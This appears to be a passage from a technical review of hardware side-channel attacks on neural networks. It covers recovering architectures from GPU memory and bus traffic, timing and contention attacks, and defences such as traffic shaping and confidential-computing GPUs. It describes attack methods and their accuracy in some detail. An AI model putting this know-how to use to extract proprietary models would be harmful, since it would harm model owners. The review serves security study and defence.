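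To train the model, Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks that varied in their dimensions, shortcuts and branches, and recorded the features of their kernels. They used 80% of the networks for training and 20% for validation, then tested the model on well-known image classifiers.

The model learned from random networks, so the test measured whether it could reconstruct an architecture rather than recognise one from its training data. But the random networks had the same basic layer patterns as the test networks, such as a convolution, optional batch normalisation and then ReLU. A network with an unusual order of layers might be much harder to reconstruct.

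### Connections and dimensions

Once the attacker has the layer sequence, they can use the address trace to work out how the layers connect. For each layer, Hu and colleagues compare the addresses it reads with the addresses that every earlier layer wrote, and they treat any overlap as a connection. If this leaves a layer other than the last without a successor, they connect it to the next layer in the sequence.

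Part of the memory trace is enough to recover the connections between layers, because a single address shared by two layers shows that they are connected. The cache could hide a connection if it served every read, but this is unlikely at the most important points, where branches of the network join. The GPU finishes one branch before starting another, so the earlier results have usually left the cache by the time it joins the branches. More than 98% of reads missed the cache in layers that add two branches, as did more than 50% in layers that concatenate them.

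The rule can produce false connections because software often reuses memory. If layer 3 writes to an address and layer 9 later overwrites it, a read of that address by layer 10 would overlap with both writes. The observer could avoid the false connection to layer 3 by counting only the most recent write to each address.

The rule also holds only for inference, when only activations produce read-after-write dependencies. In training, the optimizer update produces them for the weights too, so training should be easy to distinguish from inference in an address trace. The difference would be smaller for fine-tuning methods that change only a small share of the weights. Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

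The dimension estimates start from ReLU. A ReLU kernel reads each of its inputs once, and over 98% of those reads miss the cache, so the volume read from memory nearly equals the size of the activations. This also gives the output size of the layer before it and the input size of the layer after it. In the preprint, the sizes of the network's first input and final output come from the copies over PCIe.

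Hu and colleagues' estimates were close. For the first block of ResNet18, an image classifier with shortcuts, they obtained 803,008 values, about 0.02% more than the 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 that the standard version produces. But 224 × 224 × 16 and 56 × 56 × 256 also equal 802,816, so the volume alone doesn't determine the dimensions. They narrowed the options by assuming common design choices, such as square images, a stride of 1 and small odd filter widths, then chose at random from the remaining sets of dimensions. They didn't claim to recover the exact dimensions.

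### How accurate the layer sequence was

Hu and colleagues measured accuracy with the label error rate used in speech recognition. The rate is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the true number of layers. A rate of 0.04 means about four corrections per 100 layers.

| Network | Label error rate, 2019 preprint | Label error rate, 2020 paper |
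| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| ResNet34 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| ResNet101 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| ResNet152 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Inception | 0.117 | not given |
| NASNet | 0.132 | 0.144 |

VGG19 is a simple chain of layers, while NASNet, designed by an automated search, has many branches. The errors in the ResNet examples were mostly minor. For ResNet18, the model missed one batch normalisation layer and added a ReLU that wasn't there. Neither mistake changes the size of the activations, so the later steps could continue as normal.

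Using the context of neighbouring layers lowered the error rate from 0.18 to 0.065 on simple networks and from 0.5 to 0.104 on complex ones, so errors rose much less with network complexity.

Memory addresses helped only slightly in recovering the layer sequence. The 2020 paper compares an observer who has an address trace with one who has only execution times and read and write volumes. On random chain networks, both had an error rate of about 0.06. On networks with shortcuts and branches, the address trace reduced the rate from 0.12 to 0.10. Addresses are mainly useful in the next step, finding the connections between layers. For a simple chain, an observer can join the layers in order, so a bandwidth-only attack may be enough.

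Hu and colleagues also added random noise to the kernel features. The error rate was 0.08 at 5% noise, 0.09 at 10% and 0.16 at 30%. They concluded that dummy reads and writes would be a weak defence, and suggested that fake read-after-write dependencies might work better. However, the experiment only covered random noise. An operator could shape traffic more systematically, for example by making many different kernels move the same amount of data, and that might be much harder for an attacker to overcome.

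Another defence is oblivious RAM, which disguises addresses so that an observer can't tell when two accesses go to the same location. This would hide the read-after-write dependencies, but Hu and colleagues note that it can increase memory bandwidth use by up to ten times. They consider this impractical for GPUs, which depend heavily on bandwidth.

### What the recovered architecture was good for

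Since the recovered dimensions were partly guesses, Hu and colleagues tested whether the architecture was still useful to an attacker. They used it to create adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Their attack was targeted, so it succeeded only if the victim network assigned the image to a specific wrong class.

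An attacker without access to the victim network's weights can train substitute networks, find images that fool them, and hope the same images fool the victim. The victim here was ResNet18, and each attack used four substitutes together. The original images came from ten ImageNet classes, with 100 images per class.

| Substitute networks | Targeted attack success |
| --- | --- |
| Mixture of different families | 14.6% |
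| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| ResNet family | 43% |
| Architectures recovered by DeepSniffer | 75.9% |

Hu and colleagues summarise this as an improvement in the attack's success rate from 14.6–25.5% to 75.9%. That is the right comparison for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's architecture. But an attacker who knew only that the victim was a ResNet would succeed 43% of the time, so recognising the family provides a good part of the benefit.

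The ResNet substitutes also included only larger ResNets, not ResNet18. An attacker who recognised the exact model could have used the public ResNet18 architecture and might have done at least as well as DeepSniffer. Reconstruction is most valuable when the victim's architecture isn't public, and this experiment didn't test that case.

### The bus that nobody probed

Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker with probes on the PCIe and memory buses, but they emulated the snooping instead of probing either bus. They used an NVIDIA K40 GPU and nvprof, an NVIDIA profiling tool that reads performance counters inside the GPU.

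Using a profiler is a major difference from the Hermes experiment, in which Zhu and colleagues captured real packets. The profiler reports separate measurements for each kernel, but an attacker with a probe would have to record the memory bus and PCIe at the same time, align the two recordings, and work out which accesses belong to which kernel. The GPU also translates a program's addresses into physical locations on the memory chips, and the preprint lists this unknown mapping as one of the difficulties of attacking a GPU.

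The evidence is weakest for the connections between layers. According to the 2020 paper, the counters provided execution times and the volumes of reads and writes. These totals don't include the addresses needed to find connections, and the paper gives no separate accuracy for this step. The noise test gives some reassurance about imprecise volumes, but it doesn't cover missing kernels, misaligned recordings or wrong addresses.

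Hu and colleagues argue that real snooping is practical, citing earlier attacks and HMTT, a hardware tool for tracing memory accesses. They add that the address signals on GDDR5 run at a lower frequency than the data signals, which makes them easier to capture. These are good reasons to think the attack is possible on a card with external memory chips, but they don't show how accurate it would be.

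### Later tests and transformers

No published work appears to have replicated DeepSniffer with a physical probe on a GPU's memory bus. Follow-up work has mostly looked at other ways to collect the measurements, or at software that changes them. For example, *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) considers networks that software has optimised before they are run.

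Compiler optimisation can make the recovered architecture much less accurate. Mindgard, an AI security company, describes a study that ran DeepSniffer against models before and after a compiler called AutoTVM searched for faster ways to run them. For the image model YoloV4, the fidelity of the recovered model fell from about 0.222 to 0.126. If a score of 1 means a perfect match, the attack was already inaccurate before optimisation. The search took about 83 GPU hours across all the models and trials, but an operator needs to do it only once for each deployment. The optimised model also runs faster, so an operator could weaken the attack while only trying to improve speed.

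The same study seems to include the only published test of DeepSniffer on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Mindgard reports that the results didn't follow the same trend as those for the vision models, partly because RoBERTa's operations were unfamiliar to DeepSniffer's classifier. This is expected, since DeepSniffer's seven layer types don't include attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of a text. Mohammadi and colleagues still list threats to transformers as a direction for future research.

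Retraining the classifier on transformers could solve part of the problem. A typical transformer repeats the same block dozens of times, so an observer who identified one block could guess most of the others. As with SqueezeNet, this would greatly reduce the number of candidates.

Other changes would make the attack harder. Current software often fuses several operations into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate results on the chip. When an activation function runs inside a larger kernel, the observer has no separate read to measure, so DeepSniffer would lack the measurement it starts from when estimating dimensions. Text generation also makes it harder to infer how layers connect. For each new token, the attention layers read results they stored while processing earlier tokens, so some read-after-write dependencies lead back to earlier passes through the network rather than to earlier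 layers.

### Why HBM hides the address trace

All of these attacks require access to traffic between the processor and its memory, or even inside the processor. The K40's GDDR5 traffic crossed the circuit board, but HBM traffic stays inside the package. An observer on PCIe, NVLink or the network wouldn't get even a degraded address trace, because those links don't carry the accelerator's reads and writes to its own memory.

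DeepSniffer uses five features. Execution time comes from PCIe, and the other four require the memory bus. Measuring execution time requires seeing each kernel start and finish, which CUDA Graphs may prevent.

A well-equipped laboratory might be able to open the package. Weerasena and Mishra cite earlier work that used optical probing and focused ion beams to extract secrets from inside chips. But recording the memory traffic of a working accelerator means capturing far more data than extracting a short encryption key. The H100's memory has a bandwidth of about 3 TB/s, so if each access moves 64 bytes, a complete trace would contain about 47 billion accesses per second. The observer would also have to collect them from several memory stacks without disturbing the connections.

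Cards with GDDR memory are still in use, including data-centre cards such as NVIDIA's L40S. Their memory traffic crosses the board, so the attack remains possible in principle, although newer memory runs much faster than the K40's.

An HBM accelerator can also expose some of this traffic if the model is too large for its device memory. The operator can keep some of the weights in host memory and send them to the accelerator over PCIe on every pass. If the packet headers are readable, an observer may see the host addresses too. But PCIe is so much slower than HBM that an operator with enough accelerators would normally divide the model among them instead.

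## Inference from bandwidth and timing when contents and addresses are encrypted

An operator can defeat the address-trace attacks by encrypting memory addresses as well as data. An observer on the memory bus can still see how much data moves and when. An observer on an encrypted PCIe or NVLink connection gets the same kind of information, but about much less of the traffic.

### Why the size of a transfer doesn't identify a layer

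Like the 9 MiB layer in VGG16, smaller layers can be ambiguous. A convolution with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, the same number as a dense (fully connected) layer with 192 inputs and 192 outputs.

Knowing the sizes of more layers doesn't always help an observer identify their types. A 3 × 3 convolution with a input channels and b output channels has 9ab weights, and so does a dense layer with 3a inputs and 3b outputs. Any chain of 3 × 3 convolutions therefore has the same number of weights at every step as some chain of dense layers. For example, VGG16 takes three colour channels as input, and its first four layers have 64, 64, 128 and 128 output channels. From the weight counts alone, an observer could mistake these for dense layers with 192, 192, 384 and 384 outputs, in a network with 9 inputs.

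The weight counts of a convolutional network and its all-dense counterpart stop matching where the convolutional network switches to dense layers. In the standard ImageNet version of VGG16, the convolutional part ends with 512 channels of 7 × 7 values, and a dense layer connects all 25,088 values to 4,096 outputs with 102,760,448 weights. In the all-dense counterpart, that layer would have 1,536 inputs, so its weight count would have to be a multiple of 1,536. Since 102,760,448 isn't, the observer can rule the counterpart out. This only works if the observer knows where each layer's weights start and end.

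Timing can separate the two 36,864-weight layers much sooner. A dense layer uses each weight once per input, while a convolution reuses each weight at every output position. If the output is 56 × 56, the convolution needs about 116 million multiplications (36,864 × 3,136), while the dense layer needs only 36,864.

But a dense layer that processes 3,136 inputs in one batch does exactly as much arithmetic as the convolution. A language model does something similar when it reads a prompt of 3,136 tokens. The observer would then also have to look at the volume of activations. The dense layer writes 3,136 × 192 = 602,112 numbers, and the convolution writes 3,136 × 64 = 200,704.

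### Finding layers in a bandwidth trace

Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators*, tested how much these clues reveal on a real device. They ran VTA, an open accelerator design, on a small FPGA board at 100 MHz. They added a counter for the bytes the accelerator read from memory, and software checked it 250,000 times per second, or once every 400 clock cycles. They ignored writes because inference doesn't change the weights.

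The assumed attacker knows how much data the accelerator reads and when, but not the contents or the addresses. This attacker controls the cloud provider's management software, which often measures this traffic anyway to share memory bandwidth among customers.

Bandwidth varies between layers because the accelerator's on-chip memory is too small for all the weights. The software cuts each layer's weights into tiles and loads them one at a time, and each tile appears in the trace as a burst. The size and number of the bursts depend on the layer's dimensions. Neighbouring layers with different filter sizes therefore produce different patterns, but there is no obvious boundary between identical layers in a row because the same pattern repeats.

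To find the boundaries between layers, Banerjee and colleagues moved a window along the trace and calculated statistics at each position, such as the total data, the peak rate and how quickly the rate fluctuated. They grouped similar windows together and treated a change of group as a possible boundary. They then discarded candidates that didn't fit the known running time of any layer.

The next step was to identify the layer between each pair of boundaries. The table gives results for both steps on six image classifiers. Boundary precision is the share of reported boundaries that were real.

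| Network | Real boundaries | Boundary precision | Layers identified from duration alone | Layers identified from the bandwidth trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 4 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 6 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 11 | 1.00 | 95.8% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 23 | 0.64 | 89.6% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 36 | 0.72 | 85.1% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 52 | 0.33 | 82.4% | 87.7% |

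The boundary detector made no false reports on the three simple chains, but on ResNet-50 two out of three reported boundaries were false.

It is less clear how many real boundaries it missed. Banerjee and colleagues write that it found 73.9% of them across the six networks, but their results table gives a recall of 1 for every network, which would mean that it missed none. The 73.9% figure is safer to use, because they also write that the very short layers in the ResNets made boundaries hard to detect, which doesn't fit a recall of 1.

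Banerjee and colleagues' classifier identified layers with an overall accuracy of 95.3% when they gave it the correct boundaries. They didn't report its accuracy with the boundaries their own detector had found. For ResNet-50, many of the detected segments would have started or ended in the wrong place, so the complete attack could be much less accurate.

Duration alone accounts for most of the accuracy. An observer who knows when each layer starts and stops can identify more than 80% of ResNet-50's layers without measuring bandwidth. On a GPU, kernel start and end times might serve the same purpose if the observer can see them and knows which kernels belong to which layer.

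### The attacker's library of layers

The classifier compares a stretch of traffic with examples of layers that the attacker has already measured on the same accelerator, rather than calculating a layer's dimensions. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the attacker has profiled every possible layer in every possible tile layout, and that the victim always uses the fastest layout. The attack uses these measurements first to reject false boundaries between layers and then to identify the layers.

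The attack therefore falls between recognition and reconstruction. It can work on a network the attacker has never seen, as long as the attacker has seen each of its layers before. It would label an unfamiliar layer as the known layer it most resembles.

A complete library is realistic only if designers keep to a limited set of dimensions. If channel counts are always multiples of 64 up to 2,048, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations of input and output channels. If they can be any whole number up to 2,048, there are about 4.2 million, before counting filter sizes, image sizes and tile layouts. An operator could avoid recognition by choosing an unusual number of channels or a slightly slower tile layout, because the attacker's measurements would no longer match the library.

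### What kernel timing reveals about the input

Timing can also leak information about the data a network is processing. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) considered a cloud customer who sends encrypted images to a GPU that decrypts them internally. The cloud provider can't read the images, but its software can detect when each kernel finishes, because the GPU notifies the host. Hunt and colleagues recorded these times while ResNet50 classified images, then trained another model to guess each image's category from the times alone.

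The guesses were right 78% of the time with two possible categories, 55% with three and 42% with four. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time with three categories and 25% with four. Guesses based on the total running time were hardly better than random, so the information came from the individual kernels.

The attack also worked on batches, but less accurately when they mixed categories. With four categories and 32 images per batch, it identified the category 65.4% of the time when all the images belonged to it. When only a quarter did, accuracy fell to 29.3%, just above chance.

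Hunt and colleagues think that some GPU operations take a different amount of time when they multiply by zero. Consistent with this, the attack did little better than guessing on a network whose weights were all zero, where every multiplication involves a zero regardless of the image. They used AMD GPUs, and their preliminary tests suggested that the attack is much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs, which limits its practical importance.

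The network in this experiment was known, so the attack recovered information about its input, not its architecture. The result matters for architecture attacks mainly because it suggests a source of noise. If kernel times depend on the image, the same network won't always produce quite the same trace.

### Sending traffic at a fixed rate

Telekine defends with traffic shaping, which means padding, delaying or adding transfers so that the traffic no longer follows the workload. The customer's own computer runs the application and sends commands to the cloud GPU over an encrypted connection. Telekine sorts the commands into kernel launches and data copies, pads every launch to 320 bytes, and splits or pads the copies into pieces of equal size. It then sends them on a fixed schedule, which in the machine-learning tests was 512 launches every 15 milliseconds and 1 MB of data in each direction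 every 30 milliseconds. When there isn't enough real work, Telekine fills the gaps with launches that do nothing and copies of dummy data.

A kernel often has to wait for its data, and on an ordinary system an observer could see the wait. Telekine moves the waiting inside the GPU. It adds a small kernel that keeps checking a buffer until the right data has arrived, and only then can the application's kernel start. Copies leave the GPU on schedule whether or not the result is ready, and the customer's computer checks a tag to see if the result is finished. The GPU also has to stop notifying the host when kernels finish.

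An observer of the protected system would see only the timetable and the total running time. Hunt and colleagues could not test a complete version, because no GPU at the time had the hardware protections it needs. They estimated the encryption overhead by decrypting the launch commands in software on the server.

Banerjee and colleagues applied a similar idea to the memory bus. They changed their accelerator so that it split its reads into equal-sized pieces and issued them at equal intervals, with fake reads when it had no real ones. At a constant 200 MB/s, boundary precision on AlexNet fell from 1 to 0.03. On VGG-16 it fell to 0.00011, or about one real boundary for every 9,000 reported. On the ResNets it was below 0.0001, which the researchers counted as a failure to find the boundaries.

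Sending traffic at a constant rate is a much stronger defense than adding random noise because it removes the pattern that a classifier relies on. Random noise made Hu and colleagues' layer predictions only slightly worse, since the original pattern is still there underneath and a classifier can often still find it.

*SESAME* (2020), a design for protecting inference accelerators, includes a shaper of the same kind. *SESAME* reports that the median traffic across fifty runs of each workload was the same at every sample.

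### What traffic shaping costs

The table shows how much each of the two defences increased running time. The Telekine figures are for a simulated network connection with a 10-millisecond round trip.

| Defence | Workload | Increase in running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant memory bandwidth | Inference, six image classifiers | 14.6% on average, 19.3% at worst |
| Fixed-rate GPU commands | Training, three image classifiers | 10% to 22% |
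| Fixed-rate GPU commands | Inference, batches of 256 | 19% to 23% |
| Fixed-rate GPU commands | Inference, batches of 64 | 52% to 67% |
| Fixed-rate GPU commands | Inference, one image at a time | About 9 to 14 times as long |

Most of Telekine's training overhead came from controlling the GPU over a network and encrypting the commands. The fixed timetable added only 3 to 6 percentage points. The slowdown was far greater for single images, which took ResNet50 273 milliseconds each instead of 20, because a short job spends most of its time on communication. Training and large batches keep the GPU busy for longer, so the delay matters less.

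Constant bandwidth makes the accelerator wait for data if the rate is too low, and wastes bandwidth and energy on fake reads if it is too high. Because a neural network's reads are known in advance, the software can choose tile sizes that suit the rate. *Obsidian* (2024) describes a way to search for the best bandwidth, so that the accelerator needs fewer fake reads.

Other methods disguise the layers instead of the traffic. Banerjee and colleagues considered using the same tile size throughout a network, which would make the bandwidth more even. They timed 800 tile configurations for each network to see how much this could slow the network down. The median configuration took about 1.2 times as long as the fastest, and some took 1.6 to 2.0 times as long. *DNN-Alias* (2023) uses an automated search to alter the layers so that they produce similar traces without changing the network's results.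 This increased the time spent on memory reads by 13% and on writes by 40%.

Even regular traffic can leak information. If a constant stream of 200 MB/s stops when inference ends, a one-second run can't have read more than 200 MB. To hide this, the operator would have to keep sending fake traffic between requests. The timetable can also reveal the kind of work being done. Telekine sent 512 launches at a time for machine learning but only 32 for a graph-processing program. Training and inference appear to have shared a timetable, in which case an observer couldn't use it to tell them apart.

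None of these measurements comes from a large AI system. The 200 MB/s in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment is about 1/96,000 of a Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth. Telekine sends data from one GPU to another through the customer's computer, which would be far too slow for training a large model. Hunt and colleagues note that direct NVLink copies would also have to run at a fixed rate, and they leave this for future work. A slowdown of 10% to 22% is therefore a poor guide to how much shaping the traffic among thousands of accelerators would slow them down.

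### Measuring traffic from a neighbouring device

An attacker who shares hardware with the victim does not need a probe or a counter. When two devices share a link, heavy traffic from one delays the other. The attacker sends a steady stream of small requests and times the replies. Slower replies mean the victim is moving data. Security researchers call this a contention attack.

*Invisible Probe* (Tan, Wan and colleagues, 2021) used a network card that shared a PCIe switch with the victim's GPU. *LockedDown* (Side, Yao and Zhang) ran a program on the same GPU as the victim and measured delays on that GPU's PCIe link. *NVBleed* measured delays on NVLink from a neighbouring GPU. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) described an attack between two GPUs that share only the host's memory.

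All four attacks worked, but at different tasks, and none of them reconstructed an architecture.

| What attacker and victim share | Task | Best result from timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCIe switch | Recognise which of 10 known models is training | 100% accuracy |
| PCIe link to one GPU | Recognise a web page; send hidden messages | 95.2% accuracy; 90 kbit/s |
| NVLink | Recognise which of 18 known programs is running | F1 score of 96.8% |
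| Host memory controller | Detect text generation and estimate its length | Correlation of 0.99 with output length |

### Recognising a model from its delays

Tan and colleagues used a network card with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets another computer read a server's memory without involving the server's CPU. From a second machine, they read the same four bytes repeatedly, waiting for each reply before sending the next request. A reply took about 1.3 microseconds when the PCIe link was quiet and 9.6 microseconds when the GPU was exchanging a lot of data with the host.

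They recorded the delays while the GPU trained ten models, from a single dense layer to ResNet-18 and Inception-v3. A classifier trained on 85% of the 1,000 recordings correctly identified the model in all of the remaining 150 or so, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to roughly 2%. This is an easy version of the problem, because every model in the test was also in the classifier's training data and some of the models were very different from one another.

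Tan and colleagues then tried to identify individual layers and failed. They had expected each layer to produce its own burst of PCIe traffic, which they could isolate and classify. But when they compared a network that combined convolution, ReLU and pooling with recordings of its parts, they found that traffic from different layers overlapped, and they couldn't find the boundaries. Banerjee and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with the ResNets, even though they could count the bytes directly.

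Side and colleagues argue that the experiment's setup, in which a network card and a GPU share a switch, may be very uncommon because GPUs usually have their own PCIe lanes to the CPU. This is a fair point about desktop computers and small servers, but it is weaker for machines with many accelerators, because a CPU may not have enough PCIe lanes for all of them. Tan and colleagues cite a deep-learning server that has eight GPUs and only three full-width PCIe connections from the CPU, but they couldn't test the GPU attack in a public cloud because they found no provider that rented out machines with the necessary network connection.

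The attack in LockedDown doesn't need a shared switch, but the attacker has to share the victim's GPU and keep the PCIe link busy, since light use causes no measurable delays. Ordinary copies used only about 30% of the link's capacity on one test GPU. Side and colleagues raised this to 77% by placing the data in page-locked memory, which the GPU can read directly without an extra copy. They didn't try to identify neural networks.

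In the NVBleed experiments, the attacker repeatedly copied 256 bytes between GPUs and timed each copy. The 18 target programs were eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks in training. On a Google cloud machine with V100 GPUs, timing alone identified the victim's program with an F1 score of 96.8% when the victim used two GPUs, 89.2% with four and 73.4% with eight. (The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 100% is perfect.)

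The attacker watched only one of the links, so a workload spread over more GPUs was harder to recognise. On an older machine with P100 GPUs, the score stayed between 82% and 88%. Adding NVIDIA's traffic counters raised the eight-GPU scores to 85.4% on the V100s and 90.9% on the P100s, but newer drivers can block ordinary users from reading those counters. The researchers left recovering layer settings for future work. They tested only the first two generations of NVLink, without the switches that connect GPUs in current systems.

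Neither set of recordings included the same network in both training and inference. The results therefore don't show whether contention can distinguish the two.

### When the signal disappears

The attack by Song and colleagues needs the least access. The attacker rents one GPU in a server, the victim has another, and the two GPUs have no NVLink connection or shared PCIe switch. The attacker's GPU times its own reads from host memory. These reads slow down slightly when the victim's GPU writes to host memory, because both GPUs' requests go through the same memory controller.

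The delay depends more on how widely the victim spreads its writes than on how much it writes. At a constant 4 GB/s, a victim that reused a small area of memory caused almost no delay, while one that wrote across a large area slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds. The likely cause is the IOMMU, the hardware that translates the memory addresses used by devices. It has to look up each new page in host memory, and those lookups compete with the attacker's reads. The signal disappeared when Song and colleagues turned address translation off and returned when they turned it back on.

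They tested the attack on language models that were too large for the GPU's memory or were set up to keep some of their data in host memory. The attacker could tell when a model was generating text and estimate the length of the output from the duration. The estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true length, but only when the attacker could separate one request from the next, which was possible in six of the nine test runs on larger models. For some models, the attacker could also guess when the model had refused to answer, because refusals were shorter.

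These results are about activity and reveal very little about the model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that on most models, a coarse measure of how busy the GPU was did just as well at sorting outputs into short, medium and long. In a separate test with memory areas of five sizes, a classifier picked the right size 42% of the time, against 20% by chance. Each observation carried about 0.86 bits of information.

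The attack also misses the traffic that would reveal the most about an architecture. In one test, the host sent about 8 GB/s of weights to the GPU, and the GPU sent back about 1 GB/s of activations and other results. Only the data returning from the GPU affected the attacker's timings, while data sent to the GPU caused almost no delay, however widely it was spread.

The attack failed on a more typical serving system. Song and colleagues tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with an add-on called LMCache that stores attention results in host memory. In four configurations, the attacker did no better than chance at telling whether the model was active. Traffic peaked at more than 8 GB/s in one configuration, but it came in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with long gaps between them. Their other measurements suggest that the attack requires a sustained average of at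 least 2 GB/s.

An operator can also remove the signal on purpose by putting attacker and victim on different memory controllers, which cuts the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. The operator can instead make a workload that uses little memory touch extra memory, so that it resembles a larger one. With 64 MiB of this padding, the attacker's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96% to 70%, and with 256 MiB it fell to chance. Song and colleagues haven't measured how much the padding would slow down a production system.

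## What current confidential-computing GPUs still expose

NVIDIA now sells GPUs with many of the hardware protections that Telekine needed. Starting with the H100, these GPUs offer confidential computing, which combines hardware isolation and encryption and is meant to hide a workload from the machine's operator. According to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA treats side-channel attacks as out of scope for this design.

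### The path of a transfer

On the host, the customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory so that the operator can't read it. The GPU sets aside most of its own memory as a protected region, where the data is in plaintext because the GPU has to compute with it. A firewall blocks the host from reading that region over PCIe.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traced how data moves between the two protected areas. At start-up, the GPU driver in the virtual machine and the GSP, a control processor on the GPU, agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it. An H100 has 44 of these keys. The copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory, use 32 of them, with separate keys for each direction.

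Software in the virtual machine encrypts data for the GPU and places it in a staging buffer, an ordinary area of host memory that both the GPU and the operator can access. The GPU copies the encrypted data over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it inside the protected region. Results take the same route back.

The cipher, AES-GCM, produces exactly as many encrypted bytes as it receives, plus a short tag for detecting changes, so it doesn't hide the size of a transfer. But each channel has a counter that advances with every message, so the same data looks different each time it crosses the link. A monitor therefore couldn't recognise a known model by comparing its encrypted weights with an earlier recording.

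The staging buffer also makes PCIe addresses much less useful. A packet header may show where the data was in the buffer, but not where it ended up in GPU memory. Hermes relied on following GPU addresses from one command to the next, but here those addresses are encrypted.

### Six data paths on an H100

Gu and colleagues first posted their study as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* and presented it at MLSys 2026. Their server had eight H100s, but they gave the virtual machine only one because their system didn't yet support confidential computing across several GPUs. NVIDIA publishes few details of the design, so they added logging to the open-source drivers, intercepted calls to the encryption library, and read the staging buffers from the host.

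Researchers found six kinds of data path between the virtual machine and the GPU. Several use semaphores, which are small values in memory that signal when a task is complete.

| Path | What it carries | What remains exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote procedure calls | Management commands to the GSP, and its replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths |
| GSP memory transfers | Small reads and writes of GPU memory by the driver | Timing that differs between small and large transfers |
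| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | Work that manages memory shared by CPU and GPU | Queue pointers and semaphores of the channel used for set-up |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands that wipe freed memory | The commands and their semaphores |
| CUDA | Weights, inputs, kernel code and kernel launches | Unknown |

The clearest leak is in the remote procedure calls that the driver sends to the GSP to have it carry out tasks. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves most of the surrounding metadata in plaintext. Gu and colleagues could see which queue entries were active and how many entries each message filled. They write that the command can often be identified when a message fills more than one entry, but they don't report how accurate such guesses would be.

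An operator can find this metadata without inside help. The table that lists the queue's memory locations begins with its own address, so a program can search host memory for a page whose first value is that page's address. An active attacker could then change the queue pointers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

The second path leaks less. Gu and colleagues logged every GSP memory transfer during the life of one virtual machine, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones but not measure their exact size. Even if all 4,394 transfers had been 4,096 bytes long, they would have totalled only 18 MB, so the weights of any sizeable model must have travelled by another path.

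Memory scrubbing might expose a rough upper limit on a model's size. When a program frees a large block of GPU memory, the driver sends a series of commands to wipe it in chunks. It signs these commands to prevent tampering but doesn't encrypt them, and the GPU signals after each chunk. An observer could probably add up the chunks to estimate how much memory the program had been using. Gu and colleagues didn't test this.

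The CUDA path matters most because it carries the model itself. Gu and colleagues could not confirm what it encrypts, because the software that launches kernels and moves user data is closed source. They saw this software fetch encryption keys, and they infer that it encrypts weights, kernel code and launch settings before they cross PCIe, though they describe this as reasoned speculation.

Their study therefore shows that an H100 in confidential mode exposes metadata about its management traffic. They don't reconstruct a model from that metadata or try to identify one.

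### What newer GPUs encrypt

When several Hopper GPUs work together, the protection covers PCIe but not the NVLink connections between them. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, for servers with eight H100s or H200s, leaves those connections unencrypted to improve performance. Someone who managed to tap them could read the activations and partial results that the GPUs exchange.

Blackwell, the next generation, closed this gap. NVIDIA says its B200 and B300 systems encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. For the current Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a protected domain that covers all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack and the links between them.

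Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance overhead of this protection. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they compared confidential and ordinary runs on the same server with eight B200s. In confidential mode, that server encrypts bulk copies over PCIe, commands sent to the GPU, and NVLink traffic. They assumed the system was secure and didn't try to attack it.

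NVLink encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct copies between GPUs by 11% to 18% and increased the time for a small write to another GPU from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10% for collective operations, but in their own figures, the bandwidth for summing results across GPUs fell from 185 GB/s to 156 GB/s, a loss of 16%.

In the benchmark study, the overhead per encrypted byte stayed roughly constant, and the total overhead rose with the amount of data the GPUs exchanged. Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers was about 10% to 13% slower, which the study attributes entirely to encrypted collective operations. These results don't suggest that the hardware pads NVLink traffic or sends it at a fixed rate, so an observer of the encrypted link would probably still see busy and quiet periods that follow the workload, though the benchmark didn't include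 such an observer.

### What the delays imply for an observer

Asad and Grunseid timed encrypted PCIe copies of different sizes on one B200. The last column of the table is each size divided by the measured rate.

| Size of copy | Measured rate | Approximate time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 31 µs |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 35 µs |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | 53 µs |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 145 µs |
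| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s | 1.8 ms |
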